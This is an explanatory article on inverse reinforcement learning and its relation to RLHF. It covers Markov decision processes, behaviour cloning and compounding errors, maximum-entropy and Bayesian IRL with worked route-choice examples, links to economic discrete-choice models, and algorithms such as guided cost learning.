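# Inverse reinforcement learning and its use alongside RLHF in robotics, recommendation and language models

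## Background: rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring the goals of a person or system from its behaviour. The methods represent those goals as a reward function, which gives each situation or action a score, and search for a function that would explain the observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also infers a reward function, but from human judgements. People pick the better of two outputs, and a neural network learns scores that agree with their choices.

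Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both help when a reward is hard to specify. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This works well in chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but most tasks have no such score. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where a driver balances many aims at once and it is hard to write down how much each should count. It is much easier to demonstrate good driving, or to say which of two drives was better.

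### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of someone making a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. For a driver crossing a city to get to work, the *state* s is the junction she has reached, and perhaps the time and the traffic. Her *action* a is the road she takes out of the junction. The *transition* probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that this road brings her to a given next state s′. The *reward* r(s, a) scores the step, for instance by subtracting a point for every minute and more for a toll. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

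The driver's *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability that she takes each road at each junction. A *trajectory* is the record of the states and actions in one drive, in order.

The forward problem starts from a known reward and asks for the best policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard solution. Let V(s) be the largest total of discounted rewards that the driver can expect from state s onwards. Then V satisfies the Bellman equation:

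V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }, with the sum running over the next states s′.

In words, a junction is worth the reward for the best road out of it plus the discounted worth of wherever that road leads. Any initial guess at V will converge on the one correct answer if the right-hand side is applied repeatedly, and the best policy takes the maximising road at every junction. Each pass over the map takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, so exact solutions soon become impractical as the map grows. Reinforcement learning learns approximate solutions from real or simulated experience.

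The inverse problem is to infer the reward from behaviour. For example, a driver can take a motorway, which takes 20 minutes and costs €3, or a back road, which takes 30 minutes and is free. Ignoring discounting, her reward is minus the minutes, minus w points for every euro. In the forward problem, w is known. If w = 2, the motorway scores −26 and the back road −30, so she should take the motorway. In the inverse problem, an observer who does not know w sees her take the back road. That choice maximises her reward only if 20 + 3w is at least 30, so w must be at least 3⅓, and she would apparently rather lose three minutes than pay a euro. One drive gives only a lower bound on w, but drives with other tolls and times would narrow the range. Real applications have far more unknowns, and many IRL methods are computationally demanding because they have to solve the forward problem again for every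 candidate reward.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to learn from demonstrations, without using a reward. It treats every recorded moment as a training example, with the situation s as input and the demonstrator's action a as output. It then fits the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system learned to steer a van from human driving in this way in 1988, and the method is still very widely used in robotics. It can learn skills that people find hard to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

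A policy trained to copy recorded driving can fail when it runs on its own. Competent drivers rarely stray from the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of getting back into it. A small steering error can put the vehicle in a position that the training data does not cover, where further errors are more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the harm from a cloned policy's errors, building on an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the task lasts T steps, then the policy's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. This is because the first error can happen at any of the T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and in the worst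 case it causes the maximum loss at every remaining step. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated errors would add 0.1 to the loss on average, whereas the bound allows 10. On some problems the loss does grow with the square of T, so the square cannot be removed from the bound in general.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), runs the learned policy, has the expert label the situations it reached with the correct actions, adds these examples to the existing data, and trains the policy again. The extra cost then grows as uTε, apart from a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear in T. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage.

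*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic loss without further assumptions, even if the learner can question the expert along the way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that these assumptions can be mild. They analysed behaviour cloning with the log-probability objective given above, assuming the learner can represent the expert's policy. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the same policy is used at every time step, the loss grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward also has a fixed ceiling, the loss need not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap between learner and expert. The loss can still grow quadratically if the expert acts partly at random.

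Robots face a harder case, because steering angles and joint movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems that damp disturbances by themselves, provided that the expert and the learned policy are both smooth and deterministic. More complex policies can avoid this growth, and most robot developers now use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a run of actions and carries out several before taking a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on Libero-90, a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Single-step policies succeeded in 68.9%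 of attempts, chunked policies in 89.2%, and policies that chose every action from a slightly out-of-date observation in 94.0%. The last result seems to be partly because older observations date from before the errors had built up.

None of this teaches a robot to recover from errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports experiments that introduced an error into chunked policies and tracked how it changed. Frequent replanning often stopped the error from growing, but rarely made it shrink reliably.

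### Why infer a reward at all

One reason to learn a reward first and then derive a policy from it is that a reward can be more compact. A driving policy has to cover every junction in the city, while a reward for driving may need only a handful of weights on time, tolls and comfort. Ng and Russell, whose 2000 paper supplied early algorithms for IRL, called the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

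Transferability matters most when circumstances change. If the city closes a bridge, a cloned policy has no examples of the detour, but someone who knows what the driver cares about can solve the forward problem again on the new map. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated alternative taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

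An analyst can also inspect a reward built from a few named quantities, read off how much the driver seems to mind tolls, and object if the figure looks absurd. This advantage is much smaller for a reward model, which is a neural network that outputs a number.

IRL, however, assumes that the demonstrator pursues a goal reasonably consistently, an assumption behaviour cloning does not make. More than one reward may fit the same behaviour, and rewards that agree on the old map can disagree on the new one. Inferring a reward also does not prevent compounding errors by itself, because the result of Simchowitz and colleagues covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including IRL. The reward helps once the learner can practise with it, in the world or in a simulator, because it also scores situations the demonstrator never encountered.

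### RLHF in outline

Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that generating text fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds the token to the end, but the reward is missing.

The standard RLHF pipeline has three stages. Developers first take a language model trained to predict text from a very large collection and train it further on example answers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and amounts to behaviour cloning for text. Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to each of many prompts, people compare the answers, and developers train a reward model to score the preferred ones higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model,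 with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that developers rarely go through the stages just once, and keep updating the comparisons and the reward model as they go.

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, with reward model R, the third stage looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

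R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence. If training raises the probability of some answer from 5% to 50%, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points.

The penalty addresses a problem similar to the one with behaviour cloning. A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable outside that range, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Without the penalty, an optimiser will find strange texts that happen to score well. The penalty counts against such texts, and it is infinite for any text the starting model would never produce. According to *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning methods for language models, training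 without the penalty makes the model's output less coherent.

### Early history

Inverse problems of this kind are older than machine learning. Mathematicians in the 19th century asked which quantity a given differential equation could be minimising, according to *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (2014). Rudolf Kalman brought the question to control engineering in his 1964 paper "When is a Linear Control System Optimal?" Engineers normally choose a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and derive the control rule that minimises it. Kalman started with a linear system and a control rule that kept it stable, and asked which cost would make that rule optimal.

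Economists came to the problem separately. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of single choices, such as which product to buy, to people who choose repeatedly and look ahead. The best policy in a Markov decision process is normally deterministic, yet people in what looks like the same situation do different things. Rust explained that they respond to things the observer cannot see, so their choices look random, with better options more likely than worse ones. Machine learning researchers later derived much the same formulas.

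In computer science, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, described the set of all rewards that would make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. The main obstacle they identified was that many rewards can make the same policy optimal.

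Learning from comparisons reached its modern form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and said which was better, and a reward model trained on the answers replaced the environment's reward. Wilson and colleagues had used similar queries in 2012, but their method, unlike this one, required the ability to reset the system to any state. To save effort, Christiano and colleagues chose the clips on which the predictions of several copies of the reward model varied most, and people had to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Ziegler and colleagues then adapted the approach to language models. By 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had used it to train InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models without such training.

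## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

### If the expert always acts optimally

The earliest IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator, or expert, acts optimally. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell take the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy as known, and work out which rewards would make that policy optimal. In the simplest version, the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the policy picks a single action π(s) in each state. For any candidate reward, let V(s) be the discounted total that the expert would collect from s onwards. The policy is optimal exactly when

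Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state s and every other action a, with the sums running over the next states s′. For a driver, this means that the road she takes out of each junction must lead, on average, to places worth at least as much as those that any other road leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition from the Bellman equation in a few lines. The reward for being at the junction is the same whichever road she takes, so it cancels.

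When the policy is fixed, V depends linearly on R, so doubling every reward doubles every V. The condition is therefore a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each action not taken in each state, which standard linear-programming software can solve.

Setting R to zero everywhere is always a solution, but a useless one. V is then also zero everywhere, so both sides of every inequality are zero and the condition holds for any policy on any map. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why no algorithm can tell from behaviour alone whether an agent's reward is really zero. An agent with no preferences may act in any way, including exactly as if it had a goal. A method that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that do have goals.

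An observer must assume that the expert wants something, and then needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards that could explain the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that give the expert's action the largest advantage over the next best action, summed across states. They also favoured simple rewards, with small values in most states, as The Gradient explains.

A further difficulty with real demonstrations is that people in the same situation do different things. Suppose drivers can reach a town by route A, which takes 20 minutes on paved road, or route B, which takes 16 minutes but includes 4 km of unpaved road. Three quarters of them take A. On another trip, the same drivers choose between two paved routes of 10 and 13 minutes, and 80% take the faster one. Suppose each minute subtracts w₁ points from a route's score and each unpaved kilometre subtracts w₂. If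 all the drivers share these weights and act optimally, A and B must score the same, so 20w₁ = 16w₁ + 4w₂, which gives w₁ = w₂. The two paved routes must also score the same, so 10w₁ = 13w₁, which means that both weights are zero and the reward doesn't distinguish between any of the routes.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set themselves an easier target. They looked for a policy that would do as well as the expert, whether or not they had found the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s) of k known features, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

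μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

Since the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), where w is the weight vector and μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected total, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within ε of each other and w has length at most 1, their expected totals differ by at most ε. A learner that closely matches the expert's feature expectations can therefore perform about as well as the expert without identifying the reward.

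The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
3. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for those weights and add the resulting policy to the collection.

At the end, a designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can draw one at random before each drive, with probabilities that bring the average features within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also proved that 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. With 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total, the formula gives about 19,000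 demonstrations for a 95% chance of success.

In a driving simulator, a car travelled along a three-lane motorway at a fixed speed, faster than the surrounding traffic, and 15 features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. A researcher demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and inverse reinforcement learning produced policies to imitate each style. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane. The learned policy did too, and both spent 60% of their time in that lane. The "nasty" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and was in collision 11.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the learned policy. The inferred reward gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. These results are only qualitative, because nobody had specified a true reward to score the policies against,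 and a person chose each policy by inspection.

The guarantee covers the learner's policy but not its reward weights, which may differ from the expert's. It also holds only in the environment where the learner matched the expert's features, so it no longer applies if that environment changes, for example because a bridge closes.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different patterns of behaviour can have the same average features. Suppose that drivers can choose between routes of 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and that their trips last 11 minutes on average. Half might take the 10-minute route and half the 12-minute route, or three quarters might take the 10-minute route and the rest the 14-minute route. Feature matching gives no reason to prefer either pattern, or any mixture of the two.

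*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved the ambiguity with a principle that Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957. Among all the probability distributions that match the known averages, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, which measures how spread out the distribution is. This avoids adding any preference between trajectories beyond what the averages require. In the example, the 10-minute route gets a probability of 61.6%, the 12-minute route 26.8% and the 14-minute route 11.6%. Each extra two minutes multiplies the probability by about 0.43.

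This constant factor follows from the mathematics. Write f(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory τ. To maximise the entropy while holding the average features fixed, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each average, and call the list of multipliers w. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) + w · f(τ) + constant = 0, and therefore

P(τ) = exp( w · f(τ) ) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp( w · f(τ′) ) and the sum runs over all possible trajectories τ′.

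The multipliers are the reward weights, so w · f(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. This gives the *noisy-choice model*, which assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Much of IRL and RLHF relies on this assumption. Options with equal rewards are equally likely, an advantage of one point makes an option about 2.7 times as likely as another, and an advantage of three points makes it about 20 times as likely. Z(w), the *partition function*, scales the exponentials so that the probabilities add up to 1.

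It remains to find the weights. Maximum-entropy IRL picks those that make the demonstrations most probable. If f_E stands for the average feature totals of the demonstrations, their average log-probability is w · f_E − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of f(τ) under the model, so the gradient is

f_E − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the expert's feature totals minus the model's. Each step raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any feature that the expert collects less of. The steps stop when the two sets of totals agree, so the result also has Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. If actions have certain outcomes, the log-probability has no local peaks in which the search could get stuck.

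### The route example worked through

Under the noisy-choice model, the drivers' disagreement becomes useful evidence. Route A scores −20w₁ and route B scores −16w₁ − 4w₂. The partition function cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

P(A) / P(B) = exp( 4(w₂ − w₁) ).

Three quarters of the drivers take A, so the ratio is 3. This gives ln 3 = 4(w₂ − w₁), so w₂ exceeds w₁ by about 0.27. The drivers' choices determine only this difference. Weights of 0 and 0.27 fit perfectly, and so do weights of 1 and 1.27, but they predict different behaviour on other routes. For the paved routes of 10 and 13 minutes, the first pair predicts an even split, while the second predicts that 95% of drivers take the faster route.

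In fact 80% do, so exp(3w₁) = 4. This gives w₁ ≈ 0.46, and the difference then gives w₂ ≈ 0.74. The drivers dislike an unpaved kilometre about as much as 1.6 minutes of driving.

These weights can predict a choice that nobody has observed. Suppose a new trip offers a 30-minute paved route and a 25-minute route with 2 km unpaved. The paved route loses 13.86 points and the other loses 13.03. That difference makes the faster route about 2.3 times as likely, so about 70% of drivers should take it.

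The size of the weights now matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both would leave every route's ranking unchanged but raise the predicted share of drivers taking the shorter route on the new trip to 84%. As the weights grow, the predicted choices go from close to random to nearly always the better option.

Real problems have too many unknowns to solve by hand in this way, and a computer would climb the gradient instead. With both weights at zero, the model expects an even split on both trips:

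| | Drivers' average | Model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Routes A and B: minutes | 19 | 18 |
| Routes A and B: unpaved km | 1 | 2 |
| Two paved routes: minutes | 10.6 | 11.5 |

Because w₁ and w₂ are penalties, each should rise when the drivers incur less of what it penalises than the model expects. Counting the two trips equally, the gradient is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 for w₁ and +1 for w₂. Both weights start at zero, so a step of 0.1 times the gradient gives w₁ = −0.01 and w₂ = 0.1. The penalty on time has moved slightly the wrong way because the drivers accept four extra minutes on route A, and the model did not yet penalise the unpaved road, which would account for that choice. On the next step the gradient is about +0.36 for w₁ and +0.57 for w₂, so both penalties rise. Further steps bring them to 0.46 and 0.74.

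### From two routes to a road network

On a real map, the partition function has too many terms to add up one by one. A drive through 20 junctions with three exits each has about 3.5 billion possible routes. Instead, the computation works backwards from the destination with a modified Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the value of taking road a from junction s. The ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the largest of these values. The *soft Bellman equation* replaces the maximum with the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which is slightly above the maximum and depends on every option. The probability of taking each road is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). For the two paved routes, with w₁ ≈ 0.46, Q is −4.62 and −6.01, so V = −4.40. The probability of taking the faster route is therefore exp(−0.22), or 80%, as expected.

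Each round of training has a backward pass and a forward pass. The backward pass solves for V and for the probability of taking each road. The forward pass starts from the drivers' starting points and uses these probabilities to calculate how often drivers would use each road under the model. Multiplying these frequencies by the roads' features and adding up the results gives the model's feature totals. The difference between these and the expert's totals gives the next change in the weights.

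The 2008 method handled chance poorly. If a road leads with equal probability to a clear run, worth 0, or a jam, worth −10, its average worth is −5. The original formula averaged exponentials instead and would value the road at log(0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹⁰) ≈ −0.69, as if drivers preferred risk. According to Rawat and Rust, the error arose because the method maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the traffic. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced this with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the driver's own choices and leads to the soft Bellman equation given above. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

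Some earlier methods applied the noisy-choice model separately at each junction and assumed that the driver would act perfectly from then on. Ziebart and colleagues compare this approach with maximum-entropy IRL using three equally good paths between the same two places. Two of the paths share their first road. The junction-by-junction method gives each first road 50%, so the path that branches off alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each path a third. On the return journey, the junction-by-junction probabilities can change even though the paths are the same. The junction-by-junction method can also make the best path less likely than a worse one.

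Treating all paths equally also has a drawback. If a planner splits one of two equally good routes into two variants that differ by a single street, the other route's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing about it has changed. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after an example in which painting half of a city's buses a different colour appears to make some drivers switch to the bus.

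Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they tracked by GPS for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. The reward had 22 features, which were the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They trained the method on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

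| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction choice | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin method looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route clearly beats every alternative, but there may be no such reward when drivers are inconsistent. Rawat and Rust report that maximum-entropy IRL correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the share of route distance it matched. It did only slightly better than a model of junction-by-junction choice, whether measured by distance or by paths. It had a clearer advantage in the probabilities, giving the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the junction-by-junction model did, on average.

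A probabilistic model can also be used to predict a driver's destination. A destination becomes less likely if the route so far would be a wasteful way to reach it, so a taxi heading west is probably not going to the eastern suburbs. The method measures this waste by comparing the partition function for the remaining journey with the one for the whole journey, then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the result with each destination's popularity.

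### Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single set of weights, even when the demonstrations are too few to justify much confidence in them. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that returns a probability distribution over rewards. It begins with a prior, P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward is before any observations. It then updates the prior with each action a that the expert takes in a state s, using the likelihood

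P(a | s, R) ∝ exp( α Q\*(s, a, R) ),

where Q\* is the total reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses how reliably the expert picks good actions.

For example, suppose two hypotheses about a new driver are equally plausible at first. She may have the weights found above, in which case she takes route A with probability 75%. Or she may mind time just as much but not mind unpaved roads at all, in which case she takes A with probability 14%. Seeing her take A once raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 85%, and seeing her take it again raises that to 97%.

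The prior can include knowledge about the task. For a task with one goal, most states should have low rewards and a few high ones. In an adventure game, similar situations should usually have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards close to zero. The older method therefore relied on an unstated assumption about which rewards are likely.

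Choosing actions still requires turning the distribution over rewards into a policy. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward is also the best on average. This is because a fixed policy's expected total reward is linear in the rewards, so averaging the totals over all the plausible rewards gives the same result as calculating the total for the mean reward. The most probable reward can be a poor guide when several quite different rewards explain the behaviour almost equally well.

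The mean can rarely be calculated exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. It moves at random through the space of possible rewards, one small change at a time, and accepts or rejects each change according to how much more or less probable the new reward is. This requires only the ratio of the two probabilities, which avoids a sum over all possible rewards. The method also needs the optimal policy for each reward it visits, but a small change in the reward usually alters that policy little or not at all, so it can be updated in a few steps.

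In tests on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. The tests used two deliberately imperfect demonstrators, one that had stopped learning before it reached the best policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

Rawat and Rust point out an inconsistency in the likelihood. Q\* assumes that the expert will act perfectly from the next step onwards, yet the formula allows for mistakes at every step. The junction-by-junction method makes the same assumption, which distorts its path probabilities in the same way.

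### The same formulas in economics

Rawat and Rust explain how Rust's models of repeated choice, which economists call dynamic discrete choice models, lead to the soft Bellman equation without using entropy. When a driver reaches a junction, each road a has a value Q(s, a) that the observer can model, plus a *taste shock* ε(a) that only she knows, such as a wish to pass a bakery that day. She takes the road with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

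The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, which often describes the largest of many random quantities. Economists use it mainly because it makes the mathematics easy. If the shocks are independent, average zero and have scale σ, the probability that road a comes out best is

exp( Q(s, a)/σ ) / Σ exp( Q(s, a′)/σ ), with the sum running over all the roads a′,

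and the expected worth of the best road is σ log Σ exp( Q(s, a′)/σ ). With σ = 1, these are the noisy-choice probabilities and the soft Bellman equation. As σ shrinks towards zero, the shocks disappear and the ordinary Bellman equation returns.

Among the drivers who choose a given road, the average shock is −σ log π(a | s). Of the drivers choosing between the two paved routes, the 80% who take the faster one have an average shock of 0.22 points in its favour. The 20% who take the slower one have an average shock of 1.61 points in its favour, enough to outweigh the extra three minutes. Averaged over all these drivers, the shock for the chosen route is 0.50 points, which is the entropy of an 80/20 split. The entropy that machine learning researchers add to the reward therefore equals the average of the part of the reward that economists assume the observer cannot see.

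Maximum-entropy IRL estimates rewards by the same procedure as Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm from the 1980s. An outer loop tries different reward parameters, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each, and the algorithm keeps the parameters that make the observed choices most probable.

The formulas agree, but they can support different advice. Suppose a city closes the 13-minute route. If the drivers who used it had good reasons that the observer could not see, the closure makes drivers worse off by an average of 0.22 points, equivalent to about half a minute. If they were making mistakes, as Ramachandran and Amir's model assumes, the closure saves an average of 0.6 minutes per trip. Both readings fit the observed choices equally well. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about entropy for its own sake, though they mention one economic justification,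 in which entropy measures the effort of finding out about the options before choosing.

The taste-shock account normally assumes that the shocks are independent from one choice to the next, which fails for a driver who avoids tunnels every day because they frighten her. Economists can relax this assumption or replace the Gumbel distribution with another, but then the simple formulas don't apply and estimation takes much more computation.

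## Algorithms for problems too large to solve exactly

Maximum-entropy IRL has to solve the soft Bellman equation again in its inner loop each time it adjusts the reward. This is practical on a road map, but a robot arm with seven joints has 14 continuous state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with only ten values per variable would have 10¹⁴ states. Camera images and text have even larger state spaces. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, each a separate state. A computer cannot make the backward pass or sum the partition function over that many states. Robot developers often don't know the transition probabilities either, because friction and contact are hard to model.

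Reinforcement learning needs no grid and no known transition probabilities, but it has to explore. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that goes left or right at every step and an expert who always goes left. After 20 steps there are about a million possible end points. If the current reward is mistakenly high at one of them as well as at the expert's, the inner loop has to search all million to find it, and the next reward may contain a different mistake. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the number of trials can grow as fast as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps.

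Most later algorithms therefore update the reward after only a little reinforcement learning, without waiting for the optimal policy.

### Guided cost learning

Importance sampling estimates the partition function from a random sample of trajectories. It draws trajectories τ from any policy that produces each one with a known probability q(τ), and gives each the weight exp(R(τ)) / q(τ), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The average weight estimates the partition function because dividing by q corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory.

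The accuracy of the estimate depends on the policy. Suppose the two paved routes above, which drivers choose in the ratio 4 to 1, have exponentiated rewards of 4 and 1, so the partition function is 5. A policy that picks the routes equally often gives them weights of 8 and 2, which average 5. A policy that picks the faster route 80% of the time gives both a weight of 5, so a single sample is enough. A policy that picks the faster route only 1% of the time gives it a weight of 400 and the other route a weight of about 1. The long-run average is still 5, but about 60% of batches of 50 samples will miss the faster route and estimate the partition function as about 1. If a batch includes the faster route once, the estimate is about 9.

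The best policy to sample from is therefore the one that is optimal for the current reward, which is what the inner loop was supposed to find. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approach it gradually. Their algorithm starts with a random policy or one fitted to the demonstrations, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy a few times on the robot and add the trajectories to those already collected.
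2. Adjust the reward, which is a neural network, to raise the score of the demonstrations and lower the score of the sampled trajectories in proportion to their weights.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward, with a limit on how far it can change.

Step 2 follows the same gradient as maximum-entropy IRL, but estimates the model's average from a weighted sample instead of computing it exactly. The algorithm needs demonstrations and a robot to practise on, and it produces both a reward and a policy.

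Finn and colleagues tested it on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. With a hand-written reward, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. The researchers compared their method with relative entropy IRL, which also reweights samples but never adapts the policy that generates them.

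| Success rate | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: its own policy | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column shows how far the reward could be reused. For pouring, it was reliable only near the trajectories seen in training, and Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward in such cases. With a simpler reward that didn't use a neural network, the robot never succeeded at pouring. Learning a reward from image pixels also failed, because too many different rewards fit the demonstrations.

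The weights become a problem in long tasks because they multiply from step to step. If the weights of two trajectories differ by 10% at every step, they differ by a factor of nearly 14,000 after 100 steps, and a few samples dominate the estimate. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) shortens the trajectories instead. Its method plans a limited number of steps ahead, compares the plan with the same stretch of the demonstrations, moves on one step and plans again. The paper proves that the method's total error grows only linearly with the length of the task. However, the method finds only locally good plans and needs a simulator that can restart from any state it reaches.

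### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods replace the weights with a classifier. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to infer a reward when the aim is only to imitate. They proved that IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, produces a policy that visits every state–action pair exactly as often as the expert does. This extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching from a few chosen features to every pair. With only a few demonstrations, an exact match would force the policy to avoid every situation missing from the recordings, so their method, GAIL, uses a classifier to measure the mismatch more loosely.

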